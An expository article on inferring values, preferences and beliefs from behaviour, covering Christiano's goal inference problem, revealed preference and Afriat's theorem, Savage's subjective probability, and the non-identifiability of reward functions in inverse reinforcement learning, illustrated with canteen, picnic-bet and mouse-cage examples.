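# Inferring values, preferences and beliefs from how a system responds to stimuli

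## What is the problem, and how does it differ from predicting behaviour?

Economists, psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) all try to infer values, preferences and beliefs from behaviour. An observer sees how a system responds to situations and tries to work out what it aims for, which outcomes it prefers to others, or what it believes. The system may be a person, an animal, a firm or a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a text). Economists need such inferences to judge whether a tax or subsidy has left people better off by their own standards. Engineers need them to build machines that act on somebody's behalf without a complete list of instructions.

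Inferring values, preferences and beliefs is difficult partly because people are complicated and observations are few, and better models of behaviour would help with this. But part of the difficulty would remain even for an observer who knew every response the system could ever give.

### Policies and what one can read off them

A system's policy is the full description of how it responds. In the simplest case, a policy is a lookup table that pairs each history, meaning everything the system has encountered so far, with the system's next response. The table needs the whole history because the latest stimulus rarely determines the response on its own. For example, a person who hears the same question twice may well answer differently the second time.

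Nobody will ever write out a table of a person's responses to every possible history of stimuli. With only two possible stimuli per second, five minutes allow 2³⁰⁰ different histories (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), far more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The table is still useful as a limit, because it contains everything that outside observation could supply, including responses to situations that will never arise.

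Most systems vary in how they respond to the same history, either at random or for reasons the observer cannot see. Each row of the table then lists a probability for every possible response instead of a single response. These probabilities are usually written π(a | h), the probability that the system gives response a after history h. They add up to 1 for each history, and the plain lookup table is the special case in which one response has probability 1 and the others have 0.

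A person eats in a canteen that offers salad and cake. On some days the canteen takes orders a day ahead, and on others the person chooses at the counter.

| When the person chooses | Salad | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | 80% | 20% |
| At the counter | 30% | 70% |

These two rows are a tiny piece of the person's policy. For the canteen manager they may be all that matters, since they say how much cake to buy. They do not say what the person wants for lunch, and at least four readings are open:

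- Temptation: the person wants salad, and on most days the sight of the cake overcomes that wish.
- A flattering self-report: the person wants cake all along, but naming salad a day ahead costs little and makes a good impression.
- Changing tastes: the person prefers salad when thinking about tomorrow and cake when lunch arrives, and neither preference is an error.
- No values at all: the wording of the order form and the smell at the counter produce the responses, and nothing behind them deserves to be called a preference about lunch.

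How a canteen should help the person depends on which of these interpretations is right. If temptation explains the behaviour, the canteen should take orders in advance and hold the person to them. If the person orders in advance only for appearances, it should ignore those orders. If the person's tastes change, someone has to decide whether the earlier or later tastes count. If the person has no values to serve, the canteen needs another basis for its decision.

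Seeing more of the table can make one reading seem more plausible than another. For example, the person might express regret after eating the cake, or be willing to pay to have it out of sight. But an expression of regret is another response, and it may flatter the person as much as the advance order did. The same is true of a direct answer to "what do you really want?", which a complete table would already include.

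Modelling the responses accurately is therefore a separate task from extraction, which means inferring an abstract feature of the system, such as its values, preferences, goals or beliefs, from its policy. The observer can test a prediction by comparing it with what happens at the next lunch. Extraction has no such test, because if two readings agree on every response, no future lunch can be evidence for one over the other.

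Beliefs raise the same difficulty as values. Seeing someone carry an umbrella is not enough to tell whether they think rain is likely and mind getting wet a little, or think rain is unlikely and mind getting wet a lot.

### Utility, reward and planning

To compare such readings precisely, researchers need a way to write down what a system prefers. A utility function does this by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A person who prefers salad to cake and cake to going hungry might have utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

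When behaviour unfolds over time, a reward function is often more convenient. It assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the value of a course of action is the sum of the rewards along the way. Cake at the counter might bring a reward of 3 at once and −4 in the sluggish afternoon that follows.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less in such models. The standard method is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With a factor of 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 that is two days away counts as 8.1 today. Impatience with a constant discount factor cannot by itself explain the reversal between the two rows of the lunch table. Seen from a day earlier, every reward from the salad and the cake shrinks by the same factor, so whichever option had the higher total still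 has it.

The planner is the part of a model that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any errors and biases in that process. An ideal planner always finds the course of action with the highest total reward, while a realistic one allows for forgetting, miscalculation and giving in to temptation. A planner p and a reward function R form a decomposition of the observed policy π if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π.

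In the temptation reading, the reward function favours salad throughout and the planner goes wrong at the counter. In the reading where tastes change, the reward function favours salad the day before but not at the moment of eating, and the planner has no fault worse than some random variation. Both decompositions give 80% and 30%.

### The easy goal inference problem

In a series of blog posts on AI safety, Paul Christiano distinguished modelling a person from finding that person's goals. *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) discusses the dangers of formal definitions. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gives a precise definition of a goal for an AI system, which Christiano thought was inadequate as a solution but at least not obviously terrible in its consequences. The definition starts from the simplest model that fits a person's observed inputs and outputs. This model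 describes the person's behaviour, and the goal comes from a further step in which the modelled person deliberates under favourable conditions.

Christiano later stated the problem in its simplest form in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, had republished by late 2018. The post begins with a plan for building helpful machines that observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and try to improve the world according to those preferences, asking questions where necessary. Christiano finds the plan promising, partly because engineers can start on it at once with simple systems. But he worries about its underlying assumption that one can treat a person as an imperfect rational agent and recover the values that this agent imperfectly pursues.

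To isolate the assumption, Christiano granted the investigator unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The answer can be approximate and need not be a utility function. Christiano still judged the general case "wide open", and thought that even a toy version, with a simple person making simple decisions in a simple world, would be very tough.

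The same forum's 2018 post *What is ambitious value learning?* shows how strong the assumptions behind the word "easy" are. Ambitious value learning is the project of learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour so that an AI system can maximise it. With unlimited computation and data, it amounts to Christiano's problem. The post allows the data to include the behaviour of a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there. Such data would remove several practical worries. For instance, the system would not have to act before it had finished learning, or cope with situations unlike those in its data. The remaining problem is how to infer the utility function from the behaviour.

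Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well and emulate experts, whether or not anyone worked on safety. He was therefore interested in the part of the problem that good prediction would leave unsolved, since that part would deserve separate attention.

### Why a perfect model is not enough

A system with a perfect model of a person could use it to do whatever the person would have done. *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that learning to imitate people can at best match human performance, while the point of learning someone's values is to let a more capable system serve them better than they could themselves. A more accurate model does not help to close that gap, because it only brings the system's behaviour closer to the person's.

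An exact copy of the person takes cake at the lunch counter on 70% of days. If temptation explains those choices, the copy lapses as often as the original, and a system meant to do better must treat the counter choices as mistakes and keep the day-ahead orders. If the day-ahead orders were a flattering self-report, the system must instead discard them and keep the counter choices. An accurate model includes both sets of choices but does not show which to discard.

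An imitation can outperform the person it imitates in some ways. A copy that runs a thousand times faster, or never tires, can get through far more work, though with the same judgement at each step. A copy can also gain by leaving out random variation. Suppose a chess player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise blunders in various ways. A program that always plays this player's most frequent move would beat the player. But it is no longer a pure imitation, because it relies on the assumption that rare responses are mistakes. That assumption suits the chess player, but not someone who usually chooses salad when ordering lunch a day ahead and usually chooses cake at the counter. A program that followed the same rule would always choose salad a day ahead and always choose cake at the counter, so it would reverse its choice every time, while the person does so only some of the time.

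Imitation also involves a choice about errors, because real copies are inexact. Christiano observes in *Against mimicry* that the result then depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet exactly. Suppose a program must imitate the person in the canteen but cannot tell advance orders from choices at the counter. If the two are equally common, the program that fits the data best picks salad 55% of the time, which is not the person's rate in either case. Whether this copy is tolerable depends on which departures from the original matter, and the policy does not determine which ones do.

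The hope of doing better than the person rests largely on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, a program that only imitates an expert at a computer game will level off at the expert's standard, but one that infers from the same play that the expert is trying to score points can pursue points directly and may become much better than the expert.

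Christiano thinks that anything IRL adds to imitation comes from its explicit model of the human's mistakes, which determines which parts of the policy the system should discard and which it should keep. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he writes, "it's the main affair." In the game, the error model can be crude because the aim is simple and good players come close to achieving it. Christiano grants that the same is true of other narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it is true of designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where the consequences of a decision extend well beyond any simple domain.

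A model of a person's mistakes is hard to learn by machine because there is nothing to train it against. Machine learning improves a model by comparing its output with a standard. For a model of behaviour that standard is accuracy, which does not separate the part of a decision that reflects the person's values from the part that is a mistake. Building the predictor with a component labelled "utility function" and fitting the whole to unlimited data does not help either. The fitting procedure will fill that component with whatever makes the predictions accurate, which need not be what the person values. Christiano argues this informally, giving reasons for pessimism about the approaches he knew. An impossibility theorem, which is a stricter claim, came later.

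When Christiano wrote, models of mistakes were very simple. Some added random noise to the expert's observations, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with noise added. He argues that a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for. He suspects that describing every way people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour.

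### Whether the question is well defined

There may also be no right answer. Christiano allows that progress in cognitive science might one day deliver a method for finding what people want, but he thinks the answer is much more likely to be "Your question wasn't well defined." In the canteen, researchers could trace each choice to hunger, habit, memory and the wish to look sensible in front of colleagues, and predict every lunch correctly, without finding any component that was the person's preference between salad and cake. The fourth reading of the table would then be true, or at least require the least explaining away.

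In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader pointed out that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so placing someone in simulated lives with false memories would not reveal a single utility function. The post's author suggested starting instead from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and counting everything up to the present as part of them. But he conceded that a person's considered goals might still depend on which moral arguments they happened to hear next, and that if so, the problem would affect any scheme in which an AI system maximises a utility function on someone's behalf.

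The other worry is that people make contradictory choices. No single utility function could explain them if every choice were correct, so some conclude that humans have no true utility function. The author answered that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. This shows that a utility function exists, provided that the ranking does. Another commenter replied that "best" is as obscure as the "true utility function" it was meant to replace. Anyone drawing up the ranking would face many hard judgement calls, and would worry at each one about making a mistake by a standard they could not properly describe. The author agreed that he was assuming a best way of making those calls.

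## What do the choices of a perfectly consistent chooser reveal?

Because contradictory choices can make it doubtful that a person has a utility function at all, this section starts with a system whose choices never contradict each other. Economists have studied this case since the 1930s and know exactly which choices a utility function can explain. But they and philosophers of economics still disagree about how much one can learn about a chooser from such a function.

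### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on restrictions on observable choices, without any reference to utility, which many economists thought nobody could measure. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and a consistent shopper will not also reveal a preference for the second over the first. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how this attempt to remove utility from economics ended up providing the tools for deriving it from choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger restriction on choices implies everything about demand that a utility-based theory does. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

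*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the modern definitions. A buyer who takes basket x reveals a preference for x over every basket y that would have cost no more, and a strict preference if y would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles in which the buyer reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, for x₂ over x₃ and so on up to xₖ, and then a strict preference for xₖ over x₁.

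Two purchases are enough to break the axiom:

| Price of bread, price of cheese | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 bread, 2 cheese | 5 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 2 bread, 1 cheese | 5 | 4 |

On both days, the buyer could have bought the other basket and had money left over. If the buyer prefers more food to less, they could have used that money to make the other basket slightly better, so the basket they chose must be strictly better than the other one. Because this is true on both days, each basket would need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

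Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives each basket bought at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could have afforded. (Concavity means roughly that extra units add no more utility than earlier ones did.) One half of the proof is short. If such a function exists, the purchases can't contain a forbidden cycle, because a basket in that cycle would have to have more utility than itself.

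The other half constructs the function. Write pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at the prices of purchase t. If the data satisfy GARP, one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money at the time. The utility of any basket x is the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). A computer can find uₜ and λₜ by linear programming, so the test is easy to run.

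### What the purchases leave open

Suppose the buyer had instead taken two loaves and one cheese when bread was cheap, and one loaf and two cheeses when cheese was cheap. Each time, the chosen basket would have cost 4, the whole budget, and the other would have cost 5. The buyer could not have afforded the other basket either time, so the choices contain no cycle and a utility function fits them.

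Many utility functions can explain these two purchases. If both values of λ are 1, Afriat's inequalities require only that u₁ and u₂ differ by no more than 1. Writing b for loaves and c for cheeses, one permitted function is the smaller of b + 2c + 1 and 2b + c. It gives 5 to the basket with more bread and 4 to the basket with more cheese. Another is the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c + 1, which gives 4 and 5. Both functions explain the purchases perfectly, but they give different predictions about which basket the buyer would take if both were free.

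More data would settle that disagreement. An observer who knew the buyer's complete policy would know which of any two baskets the buyer would take, and therefore the buyer's whole ranking. Such choices reveal only the ranking, because doubling or cubing every utility would not change any choice.

The ranking also depends on an assumption about the buyer. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function fits any purchases, including the contradictory pair in the table, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets may buy any of them. Afriat's theorem rules out contradictory purchases only by assuming that the buyer is never fully satisfied, meaning that close to any basket there is a better one. Few people would object to this assumption for groceries, but the purchases themselves cannot establish it.

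Real purchases often violate GARP, and economists measure how badly with Afriat's efficiency index, which relaxes the comparisons by a factor e between 0 and 1. Buying x now counts as preferring it to y only if y would have cost at most e times as much, and as strictly preferring it only if y would have cost less than that. The index is the highest e at which no forbidden cycles remain. In the table, each basket bought costs 5 and the one passed over costs 4, so the preferences are strict when 4 < 5e, or e > 0.8. At e = 0.8 both comparisons still hold, but neither is strict, and GARP allows a cycle with no strict link, so the index is 0.8. This means that some increasing utility function makes each purchase at least as good as anything costing up to 80% as much, though a basket costing between 80% and 100% as much may have been better.

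An index of this kind measures the size of an inconsistency but doesn't locate it, so the table can't show whether the first purchase or the second was the mistake. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) reports that minimising the standard measures of misfit usually does not yield a best-fitting utility function. The paper instead works out a robust preference relation from the data and uses it to compare welfare. Behavioural welfare economics has a similar aim, since it tries to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. Researchers have also begun to run consistency tests on language models. As in economics, a high score on these tests shows that some utility function fits the choices closely, but doesn't identify which one.

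### Lotteries and bets

A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this information from choices between lotteries with known probabilities. They assumed that a person can rank all lotteries without cycles, and that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, does not reverse a preference. Their most contested condition is independence. It holds that a person prefers lottery L to lottery L′ exactly when they prefer a chance p of L to the same chance of L′, with the same third lottery otherwise. In Beck's illustration, someone who would rather have coffee than tea would also rather have coffee if a coin lands heads than tea if it lands heads.

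If a person's choices meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Suppose a canteen customer always prefers salad to cake and cake to going hungry. Choices between dishes fit utilities of 2, 1 and 0 as well as they fit 2, 1.8 and 0, but choices between lotteries can show which is right. If cake has a utility of 1, the customer will swap it for any gamble that offers more than a 50% chance of salad and otherwise nothing. If cake has a utility of 1.8, the chance of salad has to be more than 90%.

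Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not require known probabilities. It starts from a set of states of the world, such as rain and no rain, and defines an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, means staying dry if it rains and being encumbered if it does not. *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* (1990) explains this framework with small examples. Savage listed conditions on preferences among acts and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. The probabilities are inferred from preferences between bets. On Savage's account, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think rain more likely than not.

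Savage showed that people choose as if they had these probabilities in their heads and carried out the calculation, not that they actually do. With that limit, his result seems to solve the umbrella problem, since it separates what people believe from what they want using only their choices.

### When the worth of a prize depends on the state

Savage's probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose a person accepts bets on tomorrow's weather, and the prizes are picnics. The person treats a picnic that arrives if it rains and a picnic that arrives if it stays dry as equally good bets. Two explanations fit:

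| Chance of rain, according to the person | Worth of a picnic in rain | Worth of a picnic when dry | Weight on a prize in rain | Weight on a prize when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

The second row describes a person who thinks rain is likely and finds a picnic in the rain a quarter as good. Every bet has 0.4 times the expected utility it has in the first row, however many picnics are at stake. Multiplying all expected utilities by 0.4 changes no choice, so both people accept and refuse the same bets.

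The same holds for probabilities other than 80%. If one explanation gives state s probability P(s), and Q is any other probability distribution that is positive in the same states, then replacing P(s) with Q(s) and multiplying the utility of every prize in state s by P(s)/Q(s) leaves each product of probability and utility unchanged.

Savage's conditions do not prevent this. They require a person to rank the prizes in the same order whatever the weather, and both people do, since each prefers two picnics to one in rain and in sunshine. But the conditions allow the difference in value between one picnic and two to depend on the weather. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined the consequences for Savage's theorem in 1990, and Edi Karni has worked on the problem for many years. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave conditions under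 which choices have an expected-utility representation where utilities depend on events. The preferences do not determine a unique probability distribution in this representation, so Karni and Schmeidler offered an economic argument for selecting one as the person's own.

Watching how the person responds to news does not help either. Suppose a barometer is twice as likely to fall before rain as before dry weather. When it falls, the first person's odds on rain go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the second person's from 4:1 to 8:1. The second person still values a picnic in the rain a quarter as much as one in dry weather, so both people now give a prize in rain twice the weight of a prize in dry weather, and they still make the same bets.

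An adviser would still treat the two people differently, because if it rains on half of such days, the first is well informed and the second badly overestimates rain. To tell them apart, the adviser might use a prize whose worth does not depend on the weather, such as money. But whether money is worth the same to someone whether or not it rains depends on that person's values, which the bets were supposed to reveal. Assuming that it is worth the same may be close enough for bets on rain. The assumption is doubtful for bets on one's own illness, because being ill can change what money is good for, and it fails for bets on one's own death.

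### Rival representations of the same choices

With state-dependent utilities, beliefs still obey the laws of probability, and the utilities change to compensate. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences which fit Savage's theory are also consistent with degrees of belief that break those laws, unless one simply assumes that people maximise expected utility.

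For example, an observer could take the person who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.5 each and square those probabilities, describing the person's degrees of belief as 0.25 and 0.25. These don't add up to 1, although one of the two must happen. But if the person weighs each prize by the square root of the degree of belief, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 again, and the person values every bet as before. The observer has changed the beliefs and the rule for acting on them together, much as one can change a reward function and a planner together and keep the policy.

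In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011; manuscript title *Rejecting Representationalism*), Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems do not explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and do not justify the norm that people should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), agrees that nothing in the theorems indicates that the probability function an observer constructs from a person's preferences must match that person's degrees of belief.

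One reply is that some of these alternatives differ only in notation. If a person always takes the square root of a belief before using it, a belief of 0.25 looks like a belief of 0.5 on another scale, just as 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit. This reply is somewhat persuasive for the squared probabilities, but much less so for the picnics. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely has a different view of the weather from someone who thinks it is 50% likely, even if no bet would reveal the difference. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* looks for a principled way to separate differences in notation from differences in psychology. He compares expected-utility theories with non-additive, rank-dependent and state-dependent alternatives that determine the same preferences, and concludes that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. If so, choosing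 between them requires something other than preferences.

### When beliefs come between preference and choice

The discussion so far has assumed that a choice shows which option the person prefers. Amartya Sen's article *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) is an early challenge to this assumption, and Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders have turned the reasonable demand that economic theories be testable into an unreasonable demand that economists never refer to subjective states.

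A case that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the objection from belief. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly, and a helper who acts on that inference will serve Sam more wasabi. Sam can still be consistent. As long as the mistake lasts, Sam may take the green paste every time, and those choices will pass any test for cycles.

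A defender of revealed preference can answer that a preference is a pattern of choice in particular circumstances, and that those circumstances include Sam's beliefs. Sam chooses the paste when believing it is avocado. Beck, following the philosopher Francesco Guala, replies that this brings back the psychological concepts that revealed preference was meant to remove. Defining beliefs by behaviour as well does not solve the problem, because we can derive beliefs from behaviour only if we already know the preferences, so at least one of the two has to come from another source.

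In her own defence, Thoma accepts beliefs and tries to keep everything else behavioural. She would describe the options as the person sees them, and include a perceived feature whenever its presence or absence would change the person's choice. Beck objects that such a feature changes the choice because the person cares about it. An observer who lists these features is therefore already collecting information about the person's motives.

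The dispute matters because whether choices are consistent depends on how the options are described. In Sen's 1993 example, a guest declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are "an apple" and "nothing", but not if one option is "the last apple, which it would be rude to take". Redescribing the options is reasonable here, but without limits it would make every chooser consistent, since no two occasions are alike in every detail. Redescription also turns cake ordered a day ahead and cake taken at the counter into two different goods, and so favours the reading on which the canteen customer's tastes change. Anyone applying GARP or another consistency test must therefore first decide which differences between options count.

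### Whether economics needs mental states

Some economists think this is a problem only for people who expect too much of utility. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued for what they called mindless economics, in which only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, the 50% and 80% readings in the picnic puzzle are two ways of writing down one pattern of bets, and it makes no sense to ask which is correct.

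Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons. They see no reason to limit the evidence permanently to choices. Other sciences have repeatedly learned to observe what they once could only postulate, and what people say or how their brains respond could also be relevant to economics. They also argue that even if choices are the only evidence, a theory may still be about the states of mind that produced them, just as archaeologists have only pots, pans and other remains to go on but theorize about how people lived.

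Beck also argues that if a preference for coffee is nothing more than the choice of coffee, it cannot explain that choice. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has suggested a way to avoid this problem, using an account on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On this account, choosing coffee over tea might cause a later choice of a coffee lottery over a tea lottery. Beck objects that if someone merely diverts the person's hand to the tea, whatever produced the wish for coffee remains, and the person will still pick the coffee lottery. An intervention that changed both choices would have to act on their common source, which a mentalist calls the preference.

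Dietrich and List are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, Christopher Clarke gives a strong reply, arguing that functionalist hypotheses are then just hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. Beck answers that assigning a utility function rules out some mechanisms. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, and an observer has seen only ordinary days. "She always prefers coffee" summarises the observations correctly, but it is false as a claim about what drives her choices, and it will predict the wrong drink before an important meeting.

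That answer is weaker once the observer has the complete policy, which already includes the days with meetings, so the mentalist has nothing left to predict. If Clarke's argument holds in this case, the two picnic readings do not differ, and an adviser who asks whether the person overestimates the chance of rain is asking a question with no answer. If Dietrich and List are right, the question has an answer, but an observer could not find it even in a lifetime of perfectly consistent bets.

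## How much of a reward function can be recovered from behaviour over time?

Baskets, lotteries and bets mostly involve single choices. Over longer stretches of behaviour, each action also changes what a system can do next, so the system may take an action for its own sake or for where it leads. An observer who wants to know what the system values must tell these two apart, but cannot do so from behaviour in a single environment, even when the system makes no systematic mistakes. This is true whether the system is optimal, always taking the best course of action, or noisily rational, taking better actions more often than worse ones.

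### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

Researchers usually describe behaviour over time with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s' | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward function and a discount factor γ (economists usually write β). Because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the system can ignore how it reached that state. Its policy can then be written as a table π(a | s) with one row per state instead of one row per history.

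For example, a mouse lives in a cage with a left and a right chamber and a door between them. Every minute it either stays or moves to the other chamber. A camera shows that it moves half the time, whichever chamber it is in. An observer wants to know what reward the mouse gets from staying and from moving.

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the best policy for a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the inverse problem of finding the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. They thought machines could use this to learn a skill by watching someone who has it, and scientists could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

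Economists had already been working on the same problem for over a decade. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's statistical model of single choices to choices over time, in a field economists call dynamic discrete choice. Pranjal Rawat and Rust (2026) find in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields started independently and arrived at very similar equations.

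Economists want reward functions mainly to predict how people will behave after a change. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists cannot tell from past sales what a lower tax would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the estimated preferences, and if several sets of preferences fit the existing behaviour equally well, they may lead to different predictions about what people will do under a new tax.

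### Constant rewards, rescaling and potential shaping

A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. If the mouse receives a reward of 1 per minute whatever it does, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. A constant utility function fits any list of purchases for the same reason.

Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The condition is simplest when rewards depend only on the state. The reward for the present minute is then the same whatever the system does, so actions differ only in where they lead. A policy that takes action π(s) in state s is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every other action a,

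Σ P(s' | s, π(s)) V(s') ≥ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s').

Both sums run over the possible next states s', and V(s') is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from s' onwards. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition. A constant reward turns all these inequalities into equalities.

Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour by favouring those under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This breaks ties, but the behaviour gives no evidence for preferring a wider margin. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this preference amounts to assuming in advance that rewards are sparse.

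Ruling out constant rewards would not help much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that an observer can also posit a reward function that rewards a system for whatever it does. If the system always takes the same action in the same state, its policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other.

Rescaling the rewards creates a milder ambiguity. As with utilities, doubling every reward leaves the best choice unchanged. A noisily rational system chooses the better action more often when the rewards are doubled, but doubling the noise as well cancels this effect. Behaviour therefore shows only how large the rewards are relative to the noise.

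Potential shaping is harder to spot. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied it in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s' by

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along any path, the γΦ(s') from one step cancels the −Φ(s') from the next step, once that is discounted by γ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The total discounted reward of every course of action from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

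In the cage, suppose the left chamber has a potential of 0 and the right chamber −10, with γ = 0.9. Entering the right chamber then adds −9 to the mouse's reward, each minute of staying there adds 1, and leaving adds 10. If the mouse enters and leaves a minute later, the additions total −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays forever, they total −9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is also 0. The mouse therefore has no reason to change its behaviour, although what it likes is very different under the new reward function.

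### One free number for every state

For noisily rational systems, a short derivation gives every reward function that fits a policy. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')].

The system picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a)/σ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The number σ measures the noise. When it is close to 0, the system almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the system picks almost at random. The value of a state is

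V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

The sum in this formula is the one that the choice probability divides by, so it equals exp(V(s)/σ). Taking logarithms of the probability gives σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Putting in the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Cao and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. An observer can pick any function V of the state, compute r from the formula, and obtain a reward function that produces the observed policy and has V as the true value of each state. This follows because the computed rewards make Q(s, a) equal to σ log π(a | s) + V(s). Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the formula for the value of a state then gives V(s). When γ is below 1, V is the only function that satisfies that formula for these rewards.

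Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

For the mouse, let σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. Setting V to 0 in both chambers gives a flat reward function, and setting it to 10 in the right chamber gives a lopsided one:

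| Chamber and action | Flat: V = (0, 0) | Lopsided: V = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Left, move | −0.693 | −0.693 − 9 = −9.693 |
| Right, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 + 10 − 9 = 0.307 |
| Right, move | −0.693 | −0.693 + 10 = 9.307 |

Under both reward functions the mouse moves half the time, so no amount of film from this cage could distinguish them. But someone who lifts the mouse from the left chamber into the right one to help it achieves nothing if the flat function is correct, and makes it better off by 10 if the lopsided one is.

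The two functions also predict different behaviour after a change. Suppose the door jams, so that pushing it from the left chamber leads nowhere, and the mouse knows this. Under the flat function, pushing the door is as good as staying put, so the mouse still pushes it half the time. Under the lopsided function, pushing brings a reward of −9.693 and staying brings −0.693, and both leave the mouse in the left chamber. The odds of pushing are therefore e⁻⁹ to 1, so the mouse pushes about 0.01% of the time.

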